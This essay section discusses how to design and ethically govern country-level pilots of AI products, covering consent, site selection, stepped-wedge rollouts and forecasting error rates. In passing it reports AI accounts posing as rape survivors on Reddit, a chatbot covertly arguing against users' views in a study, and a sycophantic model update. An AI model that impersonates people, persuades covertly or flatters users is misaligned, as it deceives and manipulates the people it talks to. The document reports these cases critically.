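### When nobody can opt out

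A pilot across a whole country affects many people who never use the product. When Facebook removed news publishers from its main feed in Slovakia and five other countries in 2017, a Slovak could close their account but would still live among voters who saw less news. Similarly, a clinic that refuses calls from AI agents may lose patients to one that accepts them.

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) measured such indirect effects in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed most of its adult users in the United States a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Someone who had opted out of the message could still have been influenced by a friend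 who saw it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem in cluster-randomised trials, in which they assign whole villages, hospitals or schools to a treatment instead of individuals. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) includes as participants people who receive the treatment and those whose surroundings the researchers deliberately change, but not everyone who might feel an effect. Participants have to consent unless an ethics committee grants a waiver, which it can do only if the research would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is no more than minimal.

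The Statement also covers gatekeepers, such as a village head or a hospital director, who can speak for a group. When a trial may substantially affect the group's interests, researchers should consult the group and get permission from a gatekeeper with legitimate authority. The gatekeeper can refuse to let the trial take place in the group, but can't consent on behalf of individual members.

By this standard, Reddit's moderators could have refused the Zurich experiment on the forum's behalf, but their permission would not have counted as consent from its users, so the researchers would still have needed a waiver. They could plausibly argue that disclosure was infeasible, but it is hard to call the risk minimal when an AI posing as a rape victim might reply to someone who had survived rape.

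A national regulator is in a similar position. It can allow a pilot, as it might allow a new airport that some residents oppose, and voters can hold the government responsible. This makes the regulator's permission more legitimate than a company's own decision, especially for effects on bystanders, whom nobody could ask individually. The company must still ask the people it can reach. The Statement lets researchers choose the clusters before approaching anyone in them, provided they seek consent before treatment begins. A company could likewise choose a country first and ask each user for consent when they open the feature.

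### The objection to experiments

Requiring consent for tests could make people less safe if companies can avoid the requirement by not testing. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence of this danger. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding staff of safety steps, either on their badges or on a poster. Most people found it acceptable to introduce either reminder throughout the hospital. They were less accepting of the director assigning patients to one or the other at random to see which worked better. The pattern recurred across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from poverty to self-driving cars, and was just as strong among people with more education.

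The director who tests the reminders learns which one saves lives, and gives patients only reminders that critics would accept as a policy. Yet this director attracts more criticism than one who picks a reminder by instinct and learns nothing. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, had made a similar point about Facebook in 2014, when she warned in Nature that the outcry over its research could drive such work underground. Facebook was already sorting everyone's feed by a formula that no user had approved and whose emotional effects nobody knew.

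The same argument applies to AI. OpenAI tested its sycophantic April 2025 update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. A rule requiring consent from the small group but not from everyone else would have penalised the small test, which was the more careful step.

Part of the apparent dislike of experiments may come from averaging. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people object to a company's experiment about as much as they object to its worst part. Suppose that half the public rates the badges 5 out of 5 and the poster 2, and the other half does the opposite. Each reminder then averages 3.5. If everyone judges the experiment by the reminder they like less, it scores 2, even though nobody minds the testing itself. In response, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each participant to rate both policies and the experiment.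 Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, so averaging explains only part of the result.

The argument also applies only when both options would be acceptable without a test. The alternative to Zurich's AI accounts was a forum without them. Few people would accept AI accounts posing as rape survivors as a permanent policy, and testing them doesn't make them acceptable. Facebook's case comes closer to meeting this condition, because any version of the feed favours some posts over others. But users might reasonably accept a formula designed to show them interesting posts and still reject one designed to find out whether it makes them gloomier.

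A launch that affects everyone also affects journalists, politicians and the company's own staff, who can complain effectively. A pilot may affect only people with less influence, so the choice of market needs its own justification.

None of these answers justifies exempting untested launches from all duties to users. Governments could require the same notice, complaints procedure and right to return to the old version whether or not a company calls its release a test, so a company could not avoid these duties by choosing not to study the release's effects. They would then require individual consent only for releases that involve deception or more than minimal risk.

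### How consent changes the result

Consent protects participants but can make a pilot less informative, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Tu and colleagues (2004) describe an extreme case in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*. The registry needed written consent to record how hospitals treated stroke patients, and at first only 39 per cent joined. Among those who did, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who didn't. Many of the sickest patients died or left hospital before anyone could ask them, so the registry's data alone would have made strokes look far less deadly than they were.

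AI companies have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's deployment simulation used only conversations from people who let the company use their data, and it left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose for more sensitive subjects. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent this subset of traffic.

Suppose 70 per cent of users share their data and encounter a fault in two of every 10,000 conversations. If the other 30 per cent use the product equally often and encounter the fault in ten of every 10,000, the overall rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per 10,000, more than twice the rate the company observes. This is another failure of overlap, and adjusting for country or language won't correct it if people refuse to share data because of what they discuss.

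Disclosure can also change how people behave. Someone who knows that an agent is being tested may check its work more carefully, so fewer errors do harm during the pilot than after a general launch. But researchers can often disclose what kind of thing may happen without saying exactly when or to whom.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, took this middle course. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot and told them that they were in a study and might meet persuasive information, but not which version of the chatbot they had. For some participants, the chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these hidden arguments had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared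 with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants' knowledge may have made them more resistant. Other features of the study probably pushed the result the other way. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added prompts about the economy when the subject came up too rarely. Even then, four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned.

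This result doesn't contradict Zurich's, because users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for an argument, unlike most people who talk to a chatbot. But the American researchers had a randomly assigned comparison group for their main claim, while the Zurich team had none for its comparison with humans. Consent made the American study less like ordinary life, but it let the researchers question the same people before and after to find out whether their opinions had changed.

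## Designing a rollout whose results carry over

A company that wants to use a pilot as evidence about other countries has to decide what to measure before the pilot starts, because it can seldom reconstruct afterwards who used the product, in which language and on which version.

### Stating the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating what a study can support. The template covers the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the alternative it was compared with, the outcome, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and the period. It ends with the limit beyond which more evidence is needed. The template is for trials of how AI affects people's performance, but it also suits a product launch.

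For the agent that reschedules clinic appointments, a company might write: "Among adults in India who use version 3 in Hindi or English, the agent causes at most 50 uncaught wrong dates per 10,000 calls over three months. We expect the same limit to hold in Brazil and Kenya." The statement "the pilot was safe" doesn't fit this template, which suggests that the statement is too broad.

The company then lists the likely effect modifiers. The guidelines call for researchers to describe each step by which the AI is supposed to produce its effect, and how they would detect a failure there. For the appointment agent, language and poor phone lines affect whether it gets the date right, and text reminders affect whether the user notices a mistake. Clinic staff in the target markets should see the list, since a team in California may not know which countries have text reminders.

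### Choosing where to test

Researchers rarely choose their sites at random. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, cites a count in which only seven of 273 social experiments did so. The average effect in a whole population of N sites, n of them tested, is

(n/N) × effect in the tested sites + (1 − n/N) × effect in the others

Gemini Tasks was free in six markets before Google added 184 more. If every market counts equally, the added markets, where nobody had tested the free version, make up about 97 per cent of the global average.

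Tipton's remedy is to define the target population first, sort its sites into groups whose members are alike on the likely effect modifiers, and pick sites from every group. Within each group, the researcher ranks sites by how close they are to the group's average and approaches the closest first. In later slides, Tipton (2020) recommends that a group with 20 per cent of the population supply 20 per cent of the sample.

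This method is designed for education trials, which typically include 20 to 60 schools or districts. A company with only two or three pilot countries may prefer Egami and Lee's "synthetic purposive sampling". *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2025) explains that their method chooses test sites so that a weighted average of them resembles each untested site. Suppose 90 per cent of clinics send reminders in one pilot market and 20 per cent in another. An equally weighted average of the two resembles a target market where 55 per cent do. No weighted average of them resembles a market where only 5 per cent do, so the company would need a different pilot market to cover it.

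*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends choosing the test sites that minimise the total gap between each target and its nearest test site. The gap between two sites is the largest plausible difference in effect between them. The decision about each target then relies only on its nearest test site, even when results from others are available. Averaging several sites reduces random error but brings in results from less similar places, and if effects may vary a lot between sites, those results can add more error than averaging removes.

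The choice between these approaches depends on how well the recorded characteristics explain the differences between countries, and on how common the fault is. If each pilot produces thousands of examples of a fault, random error is small and the nearest country is probably the better guide. If each produces only three, random error is much larger and the company needs to use the examples from every pilot.

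Either approach is probably better than picking the easiest countries. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) warns that letting sites volunteer for trials can cause the kind of selection bias that distorted forecasts from Opower's first sites. Choosing the most promising sites can cause the same bias. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used South Asian data on mobile money to compare ways of choosing sites. Policies based on the sites with the largest expected effects, or on random sites, did much worse than policies based on well-chosen sites.

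A company may also suspect that later markets will differ from all the candidates in a particular direction, for example by having fewer reminders. Bouyamourn's own method chooses sites to limit the worst error from a shift that the researcher names in advance. It had less bias than existing methods in reanalyses of an American school experiment and a Moroccan microcredit trial. Bouyamourn assumed the shifts in both reanalyses, so the results show how much the method helps when the researcher has guessed the direction correctly.

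### Fixing the version, the measures and the stopping rule

It is simplest to freeze the model for the length of the pilot. If a security fault forces an update, the company should log what changed, when and in which countries, and run the same test conversations on both versions. It should also update the comparison countries on the same day, so that every country in the study runs the same version.

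The guidelines recommend that researchers choose one main outcome and list possible harms before the study, then measure them the same way in the groups with and without the AI. If researchers have to change a measure partway through, they report the results under both the old and new measures. This prevents a company from replacing a count of wrong dates with a measure of user satisfaction once the count starts to look bad.

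Graders shouldn't know whether a reply came from the new version or an older one. The guidelines suggest a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A company should measure agreement separately in each language, because good agreement among English graders could hide poor agreement among Telugu graders.

A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold and a named person who can stop the pilot when that threshold is reached. The Ministry for Regulation advises regulators to design each pilot so that they can stop it without disrupting their core work. A clinic that has dismissed its receptionists can't easily stop a pilot without disrupting its work.

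### Four ways to make a comparison

| Design | What it identifies | What can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, before and after | The change since launch | Anything else that changed at the same time | Good records from before the launch |
| Matched countries | The gap between a launch country and a similar one without the product | Differences that nobody matched | Data from a country that has to wait |
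| Random assignment within each country | The product's effect in each country | Effects that appear only at full scale | Some users have to wait |
| Random order of launch | The average effect across places, separated from changes over time | Too few places, or updates partway through | A long schedule and many places |

A before-and-after comparison is easy to run, but a public holiday can invalidate it. Comparing the pilot country with a similar one accounts for events that affect both, such as a worldwide model update, but not for a strike in only one of them.

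Random assignment within several countries is the best basis for a forecast because it shows whether the effect varies between countries. It needs a lot of data, though. Suppose people miss 5 per cent of appointments without the agent and 4 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 6,700 appointments in each group.

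If the company splits the trial between two countries, detecting a difference between their benefits takes about four times the sample needed to detect an overall benefit of the same size. Each country's estimate uses half the data, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The guidelines give the same multiple. They also recommend a stricter P value threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which would raise both sample sizes by about 70 per cent.

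### Launching in a random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every place eventually gets the product, but in random order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider it particularly suitable when the product is expected to do more good than harm, or when it can't be delivered everywhere at once. Both conditions usually hold for an AI launch.

Suppose a company launches an AI agent in six cities, two a month. In the first month, it can compare two cities that have the agent with four that don't, and in the second month four with two. It can also compare each city with itself before the launch, but that comparison mixes the agent's effect with everything else that changed. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) therefore advises basing the main analysis mostly on the period when some places have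 the product and others are still waiting.

Three countries are too few for this design. Barker, D'Este and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, simulated trials in which places switched over in three steps. With one place at each step, no common analysis method was unbiased and also kept false positives at 5 per cent. They recommend at least two places per step. A company could meet that minimum by using cities in one country, but it would learn nothing about other countries' languages or clinics.

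When Google extended Gemini Tasks to 184 markets, it could have randomly divided them into four groups of 46 and launched in one group each week. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) shows that such a design detects effects better if researchers first sort the places by known characteristics. Data from before the launch can also improve the design, and a company with an existing product in those markets already has such data.

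The design can still fail. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a test of a hospital programme to prevent delirium in older patients. Results varied widely between hospitals, too few patients enrolled, and the data were poor, so the researchers could not draw a valid conclusion about whether the programme worked.

Hargreaves and colleagues also set an ethical condition. If a rollout's main purpose is to measure an effect, researchers can justify making people wait only if they are really uncertain about that effect. The condition is easier to meet when a company has to launch in stages anyway, because drawing lots then changes only who waits.

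### Forecasting the next market

Bouyamourn points out that a company can't tell from a trial's own data whether the result applies elsewhere, however well it chooses the sites. The most direct test is to forecast the result in a second market, publish the forecast, launch there on a small scale, and compare the actual result with the forecast.

The company has to publish a best estimate as well as a range, because a wide enough range can never be wrong. It should also forecast each step, such as how often the agent gets a date wrong and how often users notice. Otherwise two errors could cancel out in the second market, making the overall forecast look accurate, and then add up in the third.

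One accurate forecast is only modest evidence, since the second market may happen to resemble the first in ways that the third doesn't. A small launch also doesn't test the effects of full scale. Montiel Olea and colleagues distinguish a policy's effect during the experiment from its effect after it has expanded, even within a single place.

### An example with three markets

Suppose the company pilots the appointment agent in market 1 and hopes to launch in markets 2 and 3. Fluent graders compare each call with what the agent told the user. If the appointment dates differ, staff wait until the evening before the earlier date, after any reminder has gone out, and then phone the user. An error that the user hasn't noticed by then counts as uncaught. Users agree to this in advance. This procedure lets the company measure the harm the agent would have done while preventing most of it.

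In 40,000 pilot calls, the agent gets the date wrong 50 times per 10,000 in language A and 100 times in language B. Users fail to notice 10 per cent of the errors where clinics send reminders and 50 per cent where they don't. Reweighting these rates by each market's mix, as in the transport formula, gives the forecasts:

| Market | Calls in language B | Clinics that send reminders | Wrong dates per 10,000 calls | Share unnoticed | Uncaught errors per 10,000 calls |
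|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | 10% | 80% | 55 | 18% | 9.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 75 | 34% | 25.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 65 | 42% | 27.3 |

The forecast for market 2 has a wide 95 per cent range, about 17 to 34 per 10,000, mainly because the pilot included few calls in language B and few to clinics without reminders. If half the pilot calls had been in language B and half had gone to clinics without reminders, the same number of calls, 40,000, would have given a range of about 21 to 30.

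The company plans 8,000 calls in market 2 and publishes a forecast of 20 uncaught errors, with a range of 9 to 32. Simply applying the pilot's overall rate would give eight. It has also said that it won't accept more than 50 uncaught errors per 10,000 calls, so it will pause the launch at the 30th. If the forecast is exactly right, there is only about a 3 per cent chance of an unnecessary pause. If the true rate is 50 per 10,000, there is a 96 per cent chance that the company pauses. Staff can check the count every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because the count never falls. (These figures treat calls as independent, so the company should spread them over many users and clinics.)

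Suppose the company expected about 17 uncaught errors in the first 6,700 calls in market 2 but got 30. The graders found 50 wrong dates, as forecast, so the agent's accuracy carried over. But patients failed to notice 30 of the 50, which suggests that the reminders aren't helping in market 2, perhaps because they arrive in a language that many patients can't read.

If reminders don't help in market 3 either, its forecast rises from 27.3 to 32.5 uncaught errors per 10,000 calls. The increase is small because few clinics there send reminders. The rate would still be acceptable, but the old stopping rule would now cause an unnecessary pause about one time in four. Doubling the test to 16,000 calls and pausing at the 65th uncaught error would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

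### What the rules ask for

No major framework for advanced AI requires a company to show that a result from one country applies in another. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Under that chapter, companies are expected to evaluate their models and monitor them after release, and can widen access gradually as a safeguard, but they aren't expected to provide results by country.

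California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model. The report must list the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but it doesn't have to include test results for each language. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and doesn't require regional evidence either.

The main safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are organised around dangerous capabilities. This approach makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help build one is dangerous wherever its user lives. It is much less useful for an error such as a wrong appointment date, which does more harm in some countries than in others.

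The EU AI Act comes closer for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to reflect the geographical setting where they are meant to be used, as far as their intended use requires. Mukundan and colleagues also point to voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards institute. It recommends demonstrating external validity before deployment and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

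Mukundan and colleagues would go further and have regulators require explicit limits on a system's tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence for each. A new model or user group would require a new assessment, and the company would have to name someone who can suspend use. If the evidence covered only part of the proposed use, the regulator would permit only that part. The appointment agent could then launch in languages A and B but would have to refuse calls in language C. The product itself has to enforce this limit because users seldom read technical documents.

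The proposal is aimed at services that materially affect people's rights or opportunities, such as hiring and healthcare, so many shopping agents would fall outside it. The proposal acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. Regulators would also need staff who can judge the evidence. Without them, a company could declare very broad limits and attach a long but irrelevant report.

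### Cost, delay, secrecy and refusal

Checking 8,000 calls at two minutes each takes about 270 hours, which costs less than one might expect. Following all 33 guidelines is more demanding, and the guidelines state that some research teams will struggle to do so. They advise against following only the easy ones, because a strong comparison can't make up for a bad measure. For a feature that suggests playlists, a company could reasonably do much less.

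Delaying a launch can do more harm than the fault a company is looking for. If the agent reduces missed appointments from 5 to 4 per cent, each month of delay means 10,000 more missed appointments in a market with a million eligible appointments a month. But the company doesn't know the benefit until it has a comparison group, and it can run a small launch while lawyers and translators prepare the larger one. A long test is most justified when a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse.

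The model may also be out of date before the trial ends. According to the guidelines, AI changes faster than traditional experiments can follow. Measuring each step separately helps because the company can repeat only the test of wrong dates when a new version arrives, which takes days. It can keep its figures on how often users notice wrong dates, as long as the new version doesn't change how much people trust the model.

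Companies also have reasons not to tell competitors where they will launch next or how often their product fails. They could deposit a dated forecast with an independent auditor and publish it after the launch. The guidelines distinguish between disclosing what researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the work. An auditor's check would provide some verification without requiring the company to share everything, though outsiders would have to trust the auditor.

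If a chosen market refuses to take part, Tipton's ranking supplies the next most similar site. In a reanalysis of a completed experiment, the sample selected by this method matched the population better than the actual sample did on most characteristics, even when many sites refused. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a project that compared ways to replace schools that refuse.

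Countries are harder to replace than schools because no other country closely resembles India. Refusals may also come mainly from countries with strong regulators, which would leave the pilots in places with weaker protection and make the results less representative. If no similar market agrees, the company should exclude such markets from its claim until it has other evidence.
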